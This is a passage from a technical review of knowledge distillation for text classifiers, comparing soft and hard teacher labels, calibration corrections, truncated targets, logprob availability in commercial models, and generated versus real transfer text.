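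Some teachers are underconfident. *UniGen* uses GPT-2 to score its own texts and sharpens the scores with a temperature of 0.1. Even so, the text "You are beautiful, you are powerful, you are amazing" gets only 0.71 for "positive", just above the 0.70 threshold for keeping a text. Without the sharpening, the same formula would give about 0.52.

Rescaling can't fix a preference for one class. A chat model may give "positive" a higher probability because the word is more common, the prompt lists it first, or most of the examples in the prompt are positive. The developer can check for this by replacing the review with text that has no sentiment, such as "N/A". If the teacher then gives 0.70 to "positive" and 0.30 to "negative", the developer can divide later predictions by these numbers and normalize the results to add up to 1. For a review with predictions of 0.60 and 0.40, this gives 0.39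 and 0.61, so the most probable class changes from "positive" to "negative".

This correction assumes that the preference is equally strong for every text and that an empty review should give the classes equal probabilities. Either assumption could be wrong, so the developer should test on labelled texts whether the correction improves the predictions. The developer can correct for the effect of class order directly by asking each question twice, with the classes in opposite orders, and averaging the results.

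The rest of the prompt also affects the teacher's accuracy. Adding a few worked examples made Li and colleagues' LLaMA teacher more accurate on all five of their datasets. For example, its accuracy rose from 53.7% to 67.1% on the medical sentences and from 53.5% to 56.0% on scientific papers. It is worth comparing several prompts on a few hundred labelled texts before paying to label 100,000.

### Which commercial models return probabilities

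A developer can read every logit of an open model. Commercial interfaces may return the logarithms of some token probabilities, usually called "logprobs", but several recent models restrict or omit them. The evidence for this is from users' posts, not official documentation.

The OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support logprobs. In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer reports having to drop logprobs after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini, and another user replies that no OpenAI reasoning model has offered them since o1-preview.

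There was at least one exception in early 2026. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted confidence scores for classification labels reports that both models returned logprobs with reasoning turned off. However, the list of logprobs came back empty when the developer also used structured outputs, which force the answer into a fixed format, so users would not have been able to get both a guaranteed class name and its probability.

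A user called Jiri_Podivin got an error when requesting logprobs from Google's Gemini through its OpenAI-compatible interface, as described in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*. The undated reply was that this interface did not support them yet. Google's own interface may still support them.

These restrictions can change with any new model, so a developer should send a test request before choosing a teacher. If the response contains no probabilities, the developer can sample the teacher repeatedly, ask it to state its confidence, train on hard labels, or use an open model instead.

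### Scoring only some of the classes

When there are many classes, scoring only the likely ones saves computation. Wu and colleagues let the student pick the $k$ most probable of the 60 tasks, and their entailment model then scores only those. With $k = 8$, this takes 8 runs per request instead of 60. But they warn against setting the other 52 classes to zero and using the result as a soft prediction. Zero targets would train the student to treat those classes as impossible, even though the teacher never scored them.

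Suppose a teacher that scored every class would give a request 0.50 for debugging, 0.20 for code review and 0.10 for deployment, with the remaining 0.20 spread over the other 57 classes. The developer keeps the top three and sets the rest to zero. Anshumann and colleagues show that the gradient then becomes

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = S\,q_i - t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the truncated target and $S$ is the sum of the probabilities kept, here 0.80. The table shows the effect on a student that already matches the full teacher perfectly.

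| Class | Full teacher | Truncated target | Gradient | Where the student ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.625 |
| Code review | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.04 | 0.25 |
| Deployment | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.125 |
| The other 57 | 0.20 | 0 | +0.16 | 0 |

The gradient should be zero for a perfect student, but here it pushes the student towards overconfidence. Rescaling the three kept probabilities to add up to 1 doesn't help, because it leads to the same final values. More data doesn't help either, because the error has the same direction on every text, unlike the random errors from repeated sampling.

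Wu and colleagues used truncated targets in some earlier training runs but did not measure the harm from truncation separately. Anshumann and colleagues measured it in language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens. A student trained on the full distribution had a calibration error of 0.7%. The error rose to 2.2% when they kept only the 50 most probable tokens and to 10.6% when they kept only three. With three, the student also predicted text worse than one trained without a teacher. Truncation made the students overconfident, and they saw the same effect in an image classifier with 100 classes.

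Another problem with Wu and colleagues' set-up is that the student picks the candidates. In a sample of 40 new requests, the student's top eight classes left out the teacher's top class three times. A truncated target would have given that class zero probability.

There are several better ways to use partial scores:

- Combine all the unscored classes into a single "other" class for both models. In the example, its target is 0.20, and the student's probability for it is the sum over the 57 classes. When Anshumann and colleagues did this with 50 tokens, the student got 59% of the benefit of full distillation, compared with 5% for plain truncation, and its calibration error fell to 0.4%.
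- Restrict both models to the scored classes and rescale each distribution to add up to 1 before comparing them, as in *The Distributional View of Knowledge Distillation* (2026). The student then learns how the candidates compare with one another, and the unscored classes have no effect on this loss.
- Use only the top class, as a hard label.

Spreading the missing probability evenly over the unscored classes is not a good substitute. In Anshumann and colleagues' test, this fixed the student's calibration, but the student predicted text worse than one trained without a teacher.

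To use the "other" class, a developer needs to know how much probability is missing. A chat model's logprobs provide this because they measure shares of the whole distribution. An entailment model's scores for only eight classes do not, because they mean little until the developer compares them with the scores for the other 52. Wu and colleagues could therefore use only the second or third option with their teacher. They chose hard labels, and used KL divergence only for requests on which the teacher had scored all 60 classes.

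## Whether soft targets work better than hard ones

After a teacher labels the generated texts, the developer can train the student on the teacher's full probabilities (soft targets) or only on its most probable class (hard labels). Soft targets worked better in most direct comparisons on generated text, but hard labels did better in one study. The gain from soft targets was much smaller than the gain from replacing the labels the generator was conditioned on with the teacher's labels.

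There are two main reasons to expect soft predictions to help. The first, from Hinton and colleagues, is that the probabilities of the wrong classes show the student which classes resemble each other. This applies only with three or more classes. The second applies to any number of classes. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) treats a hard label as a noisy measurement of the true class probabilities.

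### Variance and bias

In the earlier example, the student's loss on the review about the twenty good minutes was 1.61 for the label "positive", 0.22 for "negative" and 0.64 for the soft label (0.30, 0.70). Suppose people would call this review positive 30% of the time. The loss with the soft label is always 0.64, while the loss with one annotator's label averages 0.64 but has a standard deviation that happens to be 0.64 too.

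The same reasoning works for a whole training set. Write $\ell(y,x)$ for a fixed student's loss on text $x$ with label $y$, and $p^*(y \mid x)$ for the true probability of that label. The average loss over $N$ texts, first with one randomly drawn label each and then with the true probabilities, is

$$\hat R_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \ell(y_n,x_n), \qquad \hat R_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{y} p^*(y \mid x_n)\,\ell(y,x_n).$$

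The inner sum on the right is the average of $\ell(y,x_n)$ over the possible labels, so the two quantities have the same mean, which is the expected loss on new data. Their variances can differ. As *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out, this follows directly from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of one example's loss into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\ell(y,x)] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[\ell \mid x]\big).$$

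The first part is the variation between texts, which affects both averages. The second comes from drawing the label, which affects only the hard one. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat R_{\text{hard}}] - \mathrm{Var}[\hat R_{\text{soft}}] = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[\ell \mid x]\big) \ge 0.$$

A student trained on the true probabilities minimises a more reliable estimate of its loss on new data than one trained on hard labels, unless, for every text, either only one label is possible or the student's loss is the same for all the possible labels. In that case, the two estimates have the same variance.

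The advantage shrinks as the training set grows because of the factor $1/N$. Menon and colleagues saw this in a simulation with two overlapping classes and a simple linear student. The true probabilities helped noticeably when there were few examples, but hard labels caught up as the number rose. A developer who can generate and label text cheaply can therefore get some of the same benefit by training on more of it.

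A real teacher only approximates the true probabilities, which adds a bias term. If $p_t$ is the teacher's prediction and $\tilde R$ the average loss computed with it, Menon and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R - R)^2\big] \le \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_y p_t(y \mid x)\,\ell(y,x)\Big] + C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_t(x) - p^*(x)\rVert_2\Big)^2,$$

where $R$ is the expected loss on new data and $C$ is a constant. More text shrinks the first term but not the second. The proof assumes that the teacher and student train on separate examples, a condition that newly generated text meets unless the generator copies its training data. It also assumes that the student's texts come from the same distribution as real inputs, so the differences between generated and real text are an additional source of error.

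The second term depends on how good the teacher's probabilities are, and a teacher can choose the right class while being far too confident. In another simulation, Menon and colleagues distorted a perfect teacher's probabilities without changing any of its answers, and the student's accuracy fell. They found a similar pattern with photographs in 100 classes. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but the best student came from a fairly shallow teacher with 14 layers, which had the best probabilities. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) extends the analysis to the steps of training, and reports that teachers whose probabilities were closer to the true ones produced students with higher and steadier accuracy.

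These proofs concern the loss. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* objects that they do not explain why a better estimate of the loss should make the student more accurate, so the size of any gain in accuracy has to be measured in experiments.

### Why a teacher's hard label is different

The variance argument compares true probabilities with labels drawn at random. In pipeline B the label is the teacher's most probable class, which is the same every time, so there is no random draw to average out. (The argument does apply if the developer samples a chat model's answers. For linear regression, *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) shows that averaging $k$ responses per input reduces the noise in the targets in proportion to $1/k$.)

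Using the teacher's most probable class as a hard label introduces bias. Soft predictions are better targets only when they are closer to the true probabilities than the hard label is. For example, if the true probabilities for a review are (0.30, 0.70), the hard label (0, 1) is at a distance of 0.42 from them, measured as in the bound, while a teacher's prediction of (0.20, 0.80) is at a distance of 0.14. But if the true probabilities are (0.02, 0.98) and an underconfident teacher predicts (0.45, 0.55), the hard label is off by 0.03 and the soft prediction by 0.61.

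Rounding the teacher's probabilities to hard labels doesn't change which class is more likely for any single text, so a student that could learn every text separately would make the same decisions with either kind of label. But a small student has to treat many texts alike. Suppose it can't distinguish between three equally common kinds of review, whose true probabilities of being positive are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. With hard labels, two of the three kinds are "positive", so the student learns a probability of 0.67 and calls them all positive. With soft labels, it learns the average, 0.40, and calls them all negative, which is right 60% of the time instead of 40%.

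Soft targets cannot correct a teacher's confident mistake. Suppose a sarcastic review is clearly negative, but the teacher gives "positive" a probability of 0.97. If the student gives it 0.60, the hard label pushes the "positive" logit up with a gradient of size 0.40 and the soft label with one of 0.37, which is almost as harmful. If the teacher makes the same mistake with less confidence, the soft label does less harm, but a student that matched the teacher exactly would still classify the review as positive. Correcting such errors requires other information, such as human labels or a better teacher's predictions.

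Soft targets might also help just because they are less extreme than hard ones, as in label smoothing. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) tests this idea in language model pretraining. Distillation helped most on tokens that were hard to predict, whereas label smoothing should help most on easy ones, according to the paper's calculations. This suggests that the teacher's probabilities contain useful information about particular examples, at least in next-token prediction.

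### Comparisons on generated text

He et al. compared hard and soft teacher labels on text that GPT-2 wrote without being asked for a particular class, using the same set-up as their test of conditioning labels. The last row of the table shows how much results in that earlier test improved when the teacher's soft predictions replaced the conditioning labels.

| | SST-2 | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
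| No synthetic text | 94.8 | 78.8 | 90.1 | 63.6 |
| Teacher's hard labels | 95.0 | 80.7 | 90.8 | 63.0 |
| Teacher's soft predictions | 95.3 | 81.4 | 91.7 | 65.1 |
| Gain from softness | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Gain from replacing conditioning labels | 2.5 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

Soft predictions did better than hard labels on all four tasks, but by only 0.3 to 2.1 points, whereas replacing the conditioning labels gained 2.5 to 6.8 points. A developer whose teacher provides only hard labels would still get most of the improvement.

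Some of the differences between hard and soft labels are small enough to be due to chance. The soft scores are averages over five runs, with standard errors of 0.1 for SST-2, 0.4 for RTE, and 0.5 for CoLA and MRPC. If the hard scores varied as much, the difference would be about three standard errors on CoLA, about two on SST-2, and only a little over one on RTE and MRPC. The RTE difference of 0.7 points amounts to about two sentence pairs.

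CoLA is also the only task on which the student did slightly worse with hard-labelled synthetic text than with no synthetic text. The teacher may be unsure about many of GPT-2's sentences for this task, since it is often debatable whether an odd sentence is grammatical. Hard labels would treat these uncertain judgments as certain.

Since the student was as large as the teacher, it could in principle have matched the soft predictions perfectly by becoming a copy of the teacher. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues tested a much smaller student, a convolutional network with 1.1 million parameters, against a BERT-large teacher with 340 million. The task was to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics. Trained on GPT-2's text, the student reached 62.9% accuracy with the teacher's hard labels and 64.2% with soft predictions. The standard errors over five restarts were 0.22 and 0.13 points, so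 the difference of 1.3 points is about five times its own standard error. But these errors reflect only the variation between training runs, and a new set of generated texts or a different teacher could change the result.

With hard labels, the student scored the same as when it was distilled on the 1,000 real examples alone, so in this experiment the generated text helped only when the student learned from soft predictions. The teacher's top class was right on only 67% of the test questions, and many questions could plausibly fit more than one topic. Soft predictions should help in such a case under both the variance argument and Hinton and colleagues' explanation, and the experiment can't separate the two.

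### A safety classifier that did better with hard labels

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a small classifier to detect harmful requests to a chatbot and harmful responses. The teacher was Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, and the student was a DeBERTa model with 435 million. They tried different temperatures for the teacher's logits, including zero, which gives hard labels. Hard labels gave the best average score over four benchmarks, and Lee and colleagues used them in all their other experiments.

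One possible reason is that there were only two classes, harmful and harmless, so each example had one wrong answer and the teacher had nothing to rank it against. But He and colleagues' four tasks also had two classes, and soft predictions did better on all of them.

Poor calibration is another possible explanation, but simple overconfidence is unlikely to be the whole of it. A higher temperature makes an overconfident teacher less confident, so one of the temperatures above zero might have been expected to help. However, a single temperature can't correct a teacher that leans towards one class, and a high temperature can make the targets too flat. Lee and colleagues describe changing the temperature only for the teacher. If the teacher gives "harmful" a probability of 0.98 at a temperature of 1, it gives about 0.73 at a temperature of 4, and the student learns to predict 0.73.

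Poor ranking by the teacher may be a better explanation. Lee and colleagues chose between temperatures by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which measures how well a classifier ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones. With two classes, every temperature above zero preserves the teacher's ranking of the inputs. Hard labels keep only which side of the threshold each input is on. If the teacher had ranked inputs well, soft predictions should have improved the student's AUPRC.

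But the teacher ranked inputs rather poorly. Its average AUPRC was 0.772, compared with 0.836 for the student, and on one benchmark of real chatbot requests it scored 0.482 to the student's 0.755. Suppose the teacher gives a dangerous request a 0.60 probability of being harmful and a merely rude one 0.95. Training on these soft predictions teaches the student to rank the two in the wrong order. If both are simply labeled harmful, the student can order them by what it has learned from other examples. This explanation fits the scores, but testing it would require a similar comparison with a teacher that ranks inputs better.

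The comparison was also less sharp because the loss mixed the two kinds of target. Lee and colleagues gave half the weight to the teacher's probabilities and half to a hard label, which was the dataset's own label for real examples and the teacher's thresholded answer for synthetic ones. If the teacher gave a synthetic text a 0.60 probability of being harmful at a temperature of 1, the combined target was 0.80, compared with 1 in the hard-label run. Their result therefore shows that hard labels did better than an equal mixture of hard and soft ones, but not how soft predictions would have done alone.

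### Accuracy and realistic probabilities

AUPRC depends only on the order of a classifier's scores, and accuracy only on its top class, so neither measures whether the probabilities are realistic. Soft labels may do more to make the probabilities realistic than to improve either metric. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared hard and soft labels from human annotators instead of a teacher. The soft label was the share of annotators who chose each class, and the hard label was the majority's choice. They trained small classifiers on top of a fixed pretrained model, with ten runs for each kind of label.

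| Dataset | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft | KL divergence, hard | KL divergence, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN (how polite is a text?) | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H (photographs, chosen to include ambiguous ones) | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels clearly improved accuracy only on ChaosNLI, which has 100 annotators per example. But on all three datasets they brought the classifiers' probabilities closer to the annotators', lowering the KL divergence by 13 to 32%. The classifiers' predictions were also more often uncertain on the examples that annotators were unsure about, which is useful if, for example, a system sends uncertain cases to a person. An overconfident teacher's predictions would not bring the same benefit.

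### Mixing hard and soft targets

Several recent papers recommend combining soft and hard labels. On generated text, the effect depends on where the hard label comes from. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so training on two labels for the same text is equivalent to training on their weighted average. If the teacher's prediction is (0.30, 0.70) and the hard label is its own top class, an equal mixture gives (0.15, 0.85). This adds no information and only makes the target more confident, much as dividing the teacher's logits by a temperature of 0.5 would. A human label on a real example can add information because it can differ from the teacher's top class.

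Wu and colleagues trained a 60-class request classifier with a loss that combined the correct label, the teacher's top class and the teacher's full probabilities. They did not test hard and soft labels separately, but their results show how easily other choices could hide the difference. The training schedule affected agreement with the teacher more than the change of labels did. One student trained on the teacher's scores for all 60 classes agreed with the teacher on 143 of 200 test requests. Another, trained with the same data and starting point but in a single pass at a very low learning rate, agreed on 155. An earlier student, trained partly on top-class labels and with only eight classes scored per request, agreed on 150.

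The strongest evidence for mixing hard labels with soft predictions comes from text generation. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, distilled language models and found that soft predictions mixed with hard labels, which were tokens sampled from the teacher, consistently did better than soft predictions alone. Adding the hard labels made the student match the teacher less closely on text the teacher had written, but it reduced the errors that build up when a model continues its own text. For example, one wrong sign in a calculation can make every later step wrong. A classifier gives a single answer and doesn't continue from its own output, so it can't benefit in this way.

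Jindal and Ju (2026), in *SMolLM*, found a similar problem with soft predictions in a small model that generates the text codes chemists use for molecules. Distillation lowered the share of valid codes from 98% to about 90%. They attribute the drop to soft labels that spread probability onto invalid characters. In a classifier, a small probability on a wrong class usually doesn't change the answer.

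Work on images is closer to classification, but the results conflict. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pool-Select-Refine for Allocation-Aware Generative Dataset Distillation*, trained students on 1 to 100 generated images per class, and soft labels matched or beat hard ones at every size. They had discarded most images that the teacher assigned to a class other than the requested one, so the teacher's top class nearly always matched the requested class, which makes the comparison a fairly clean test of whether softness itself helps.

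*CaO2* (2025) reports more mixed results on two sets of ten classes. With one generated image per class, hard labels gave higher accuracy than soft labels, at 19.9% versus 18.2% on dog breeds and 31.8% versus 22.6% on classes that are easy to tell apart. With 50 images per class, soft labels were ahead by 9.4 points on dog breeds and 9.7 on the easy classes. Neither explanation for the benefit of soft labels predicts this pattern. The variance argument implies that soft labels help most when data are scarce. Hinton and colleagues' account suggests a larger gain for dog breeds, which resemble each other, but with 50 images per class their gain was slightly smaller. One likely factor is the teacher, whose predictions may be unreliable on unusual generated images. In another test in the same paper, a student trained on a poor teacher's soft labels reached 1% accuracy on 100 classes, no better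 than guessing.

In *Hard Labels In!*, Cui, Tong and colleagues (2026) found a clearer use for hard labels. Developers often train on several crops of each image and store the teacher's soft prediction for each crop. The teacher may classify a crop that shows only part of a cat as a rabbit, and such errors don't average out when there are few crops per image. Cui and colleagues trained first on soft labels, then on the hard label of the whole image, then on soft labels again. This gave 42.7% accuracy on ImageNet, nine points more than an earlier method for saving storage.

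The hard label helped there because it was more reliable than the teacher's prediction from a fragment. Something similar could happen with text if the teacher can process only the first part of a long document. But when the teacher processes an entire generated review, the only other label is usually the conditioning label, which is often less reliable than the teacher's prediction.

A developer can find out which targets work best for a particular text classifier by training it on soft, hard and mixed targets and comparing the results. This takes a few more training runs but no more calls to the teacher, because the saved probabilities already contain the hard labels. The validation examples need human labels, and the measure should suit the classifier's purpose, since soft labels can improve its probabilities without changing its accuracy.

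## What text aimed at the task's domain adds to distillation

In each of the four main experiments, adding generated text to the real examples used for distillation improved the student's performance. Tang and colleagues distilled BERT-large into a one-layer LSTM with 1 to 3 million parameters, using 800,000 generated sentences per task. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues started with only 100 real examples per class and trained a convolutional network with 1.1 million parameters to sort news stories (AG News), encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) and questions (Yahoo Answers) by topic. He and colleagues distilled the 24-layer RoBERTa-large into the six-layer DistilRoBERTa, using 40 times as much generated text as real text. Lee and colleagues trained their 435-million-parameter safety classifier on 100,000 extra harmful requests written by a language model.

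| Student | Test | Real text only | With generated text | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | SST-2 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| LSTM | CoLA | 0.0 | 40.0 | 60.5 |
| Convolutional network | AG News | 86.9 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| Convolutional network | DBPedia | 95.0 | 96.3 | 97.1 |
| Convolutional network | Yahoo Answers | 62.9 | 64.2 | 67.0 |
| DistilRoBERTa | GLUE average | 81.5 | 84.3 | 86.5 |
| Safety classifier | Mean AUPRC × 100 | 79.6 | 83.6 | 77.2 |

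With generated text, the convolutional network matched its teacher on news stories but closed only about a third of the gap on Yahoo questions. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues also tried another network design of about the same size. This second network gained 2.5 points on news, 0.6 on encyclopedia entries and 2.8 on questions, while the first gained 3.0, 1.3 and 1.3. The gain on any one dataset is therefore uncertain by a point or more.

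The safety classifier was ahead of its teacher even without the generated requests. Adding them improved its ranking much more than its yes-or-no decisions, for which mean F1 rose only from 0.727 to 0.736. A 184-million-parameter student trained with the generated requests had a mean AUPRC of 0.809, higher than the 0.796 of the 435-million-parameter student, more than twice its size, trained without them.

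None of the comparisons in the table shows why the generated text helped. It gives the student more examples, which may resemble the task's inputs more or less closely. The student also trains for longer, unless the developer cuts the number of passes through the data. Tang and colleagues trained every student for 30 passes, so a CoLA student processed about 255,000 examples, counting repeats, when trained on the 8,500 real sentences, and 24 million when trained on the 800,000 generated ones. They kept the version of each student that did best on development data, which protects against training too long but not against stopping too early. The student that scored 0 on CoLA might have learned something from the same sentences with more passes. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues' news student similarly went from 400 examples to 14,000.

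### Generated text against edited text

Tang and colleagues compared text sources more fairly by making all their transfer sets the same size. Besides the tasks introduced earlier, they used STS-B, in which the student rates how similar two sentences are and is scored on the correlation between its ratings and people's. The MRPC column shows F1.

| Transfer set | SST-2 | CoLA | STS-B | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
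| None | 88.4 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| Edited training sentences | 90.7 | 27.5 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| IMDb sentences | 92.0 | 18.8 | – | – |
| Transformer-XL text | 91.9 | 36.5 | 82.0 | 85.1 |
| GPT-2 text | 92.7 | 40.0 | 82.1 | 85.5 |

On all four tasks, training sentences edited by masking and swapping words produced more than half of the gain that GPT-2's text did. On STS-B they produced 12.9 of the 13.9 points. This part of the gain could come from the extra text or from the longer training. Replacing the edited sentences with GPT-2's text added another 2.0 points on SST-2, 12.5 on CoLA, 1.0 on STS-B and 3.1 on MRPC. These smaller differences are the better estimate of what GPT-2's writing contributed, because the amount of text and the number of passes were the same.

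He and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with a student already pretrained on English text. They compared GPT-2 with word substitution and back-translation through German. The table shows four of the eight tasks they averaged.

| Training data | CoLA | RTE | SST-2 | QNLI | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text, no teacher | 55.9 | 73.3 | 93.2 | 90.6 | 81.2 |
| Real text, with teacher | 53.0 | 75.0 | 93.5 | 91.0 | 81.5 |
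| Plus word substitution | 52.2 | 76.2 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Plus back-translation | 55.0 | 77.2 | 94.9 | 92.1 | 82.9 |
| Plus GPT-2 text | 58.6 | 79.7 | 95.3 | 92.7 | 84.3 |

Distillation on the real text alone raised the average score by only 0.3 points, and it lowered the score on CoLA. Adding back-translated text raised the average by another 1.4 points, and using GPT-2's text instead raised it by 1.4 more. Over half of GPT-2's lead over back-translation came from CoLA and RTE. For RTE, back-translation supplied about 40 paraphrases of each of 2,500 pairs, while GPT-2 supplied 100,000 pairs that could introduce new people, places and events. On tasks with hundreds of thousands of real examples, scores with the two kinds of text differed by less than a point.

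The CoLA test has only about 1,000 sentences, so a lead of 3.6 points could be largely luck. But GPT-2's text beat back-translation on all eight tasks. If the two were equally good, that would happen about one time in 256.

He and colleagues also list an average score of 83.5 for another team's method, MATE-KD, using the same student architecture. MATE-KD alters training sentences so that the student and teacher disagree about them. The comparison is rough because the two teams' training set-ups may differ, but it suggests that well-chosen edits can provide much of the benefit of newly written text.

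In Lee and colleagues' experiment, simple word edits raised the safety classifier's mean AUPRC from 0.796 to 0.816, half as much as generated requests did, but lowered its mean F1 from 0.727 to 0.713. Swapping or deleting a word can make a dangerous request harmless or meaningless, though it isn't clear from the published scores whether this caused the drop.

The benefit of the generated requests also varied by benchmark. AUPRC rose by 0.092 on OpenAI's moderation data and by 0.072 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot requests. It rose by only 0.004 on HarmBench and fell by 0.007 on WildGuardMix. WildGuardMix also supplied the student's real training data, so the student already had many examples suited to that test.

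The format of the examples may have helped too. The two benchmarks with large gains contain requests without responses. Lee and colleagues used each generated request three times, once with a refusal, once with a harmful response and once with no response. They included the last version so that the classifier could judge a request by itself. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on more examples in that format, which a developer could also create by removing the responses from real examples.

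### How closely the text has to match

The clearest evidence that the text should resemble the task's inputs comes from CoLA. Tang and colleagues' student scored 40.0 when trained on GPT-2's imitations of CoLA sentences and 18.8 when trained on the same number of film-review sentences. Even edited CoLA sentences did better than unedited film-review sentences.

The kind of error probably matters more than the number of ungrammatical sentences, since reviewers seldom make the mistakes that CoLA tests. A shortage of ungrammatical sentences is an unlikely explanation, because the 800,000 film-review sentences include about 86,000 unacceptable ones (one for every 8.35 acceptable sentences), compared with about 2,500 in the real CoLA training data.

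Poorly matched text was still better than none. The film-review sentences raised the CoLA student's score well above the 9.5 it reached with ordinary training on the human labels. In a more extreme example, Ma, Wang and colleagues (*Prompting to Distill*, 2022) distilled a BERT classifier into a six-layer version without any of the original training data, and compared several substitutes.

| Transfer set | AG News | DBPedia | IMDb |
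|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 85.4 | 93.9 | 77.1 |
| Text built to make the teacher confident | 90.4 | 98.2 | 79.8 |
| Teacher's real training data | 94.1 | 99.3 | 87.1 |

The text in the middle row comes from an older method that searches for inputs the teacher assigns to a class with high confidence. The resulting text contains relevant words such as "indonesia" and "civilian" but no grammar. On news topics, the student trained on this text was 5.0 points more accurate than the one trained on random text and 3.7 points less accurate than the one trained on real data. On film reviews, it gained only 2.7 points over random text and was 7.3 points behind real data. A few words can often identify a topic, but sentiment depends more on how words combine, so a sentiment student needs text that reads like a review.

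The high scores for random text on AG News, where guessing would give 25%, may come from the student's starting weights. Ma and colleagues' own method starts the student with weights from the teacher. If they did the same for these baselines, the student already had much of the teacher's knowledge, and training on random text only had to restore what was lost in making the model smaller. An LSTM that starts from scratch would probably gain far less from random text.

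Some ways of matching the training text to the task may not matter much. In *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short*, Tamber, Kazi and colleagues (2025) studied search engines rather than classifiers. Their teacher scored how well each of 20 passages answered a query, and a student of about 110 million parameters learned to reproduce the distribution of those scores. Llama-3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, wrote the queries from passages in the collection that the student would later search.

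In SciFact, one of the collections, each test query is a scientific claim. The student scored 74.3 without any training, 74.7 after training on generated claims, and 75.5 after training on the same number of ordinary search queries. In another collection, whose real queries include titles, training on generated titles gave the best score, but by only 0.3 points. All the generated queries were about passages from the right collection, which may have mattered more than matching the type of query.

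### Generated text against real unlabelled text

A developer with plenty of real unlabelled text can have the teacher label that instead of generated text. Tang and colleagues made an early comparison of the two on SST-2. Training on GPT-2's text gave 92.7% accuracy, and the same number of real IMDb sentences gave 92.0%. They interpret this as a win for generated text, but the difference is about 13 answers on a test of about 1,800 sentences. Text from their other generator, Transformer-XL, gave 91.9%, slightly below the IMDb sentences.

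The IMDb sentences also differed in form from SST-2's training data, which includes many fragments, such as "the cinematography to the outstanding soundtrack and unconventional narrative". GPT-2 had trained on these fragments, whereas the IMDb set consisted of whole sentences. The experiment therefore shows that text generated to imitate the task's data can be about as useful as real text from a similar source, but not that it can replace the real inputs a deployed classifier receives.

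Tamber and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, though again for search. They trained the same student on either real Bing queries or queries written by Llama-3.1, matching the passages as closely as possible. For some of the generated queries, the prompt included real Bing queries as examples. The scores measure how high the relevant passages rank among the top ten results on tests from 2019 and 2020.

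| Training queries | Number | 2019 test | 2020 test | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.3 | 54.6 | 55.5 |
| Human | 56,000 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 72.5 |
| Generated, with examples | 56,000 | 71.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Generated, without examples | 56,000 | 70.8 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| Generated, with examples | 96,000 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Generated, without examples | 98,000 | 74.0 | 71.8 | 72.9 |

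With equal numbers of queries, training on human queries scored 1.5 to 1.8 points higher on average than training on generated ones. Adding about 40,000 generated queries closed that gap. Tamber and colleagues conclude that neither source is clearly superior, which seems right, since each test has only about 50 queries and the source that scores higher changes from one test to the other. Training on either source added at least 15 points over no training, so the choice between them mattered little.

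Two details of the setup may have disadvantaged the human queries. The teacher had already trained on them, which can make its scores less informative. Tamber and colleagues also kept only queries whose original passage the teacher ranked first. This filter removed a larger share of the human queries, possibly including some that were realistic but difficult.

Ma and colleagues report that, on some datasets, students trained only on GPT-2's text did about as well as students distilled on the real training data. That data was also the teacher's own training set, so the result does not show how generated text compares with real text the teacher hadn't seen. To keep the generated text useful, they trained a smaller language model to write the opening words of each text, which GPT-2 then completed. They rewarded the smaller model when the teacher was more confident than the student in the teacher's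 chosen class.

More recent classification studies leave the same gap. The large deficit Lago and colleagues found for synthetic training sets could come from the text or from the generator's labels, since both changed together. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), which studies languages with little labelled data, found that small classifiers improved more from synthetic examples than from the small set of human-labelled examples a language model used to write them. This result is useful to a developer who has only the small set, but it gives little guidance to one who has a large collection of real text.

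None of these experiments compares a text classifier trained on generated text with one trained on an equal amount of fresh real text from exactly the task's own source, using the same teacher to label both sets. A developer whose classifier is already in use can run this test with only, say, 10,000 incoming texts, 10,000 generated ones and a few hundred human-labelled texts for evaluating the two students.

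### The size of the generator

The generator's size has made only a modest difference, although a better generator should produce text closer to the task's own. He et al. fine-tuned GPT-2 in three sizes, the largest about six times the smallest. They tested the generated text in self-training, not in distillation to a smaller model.

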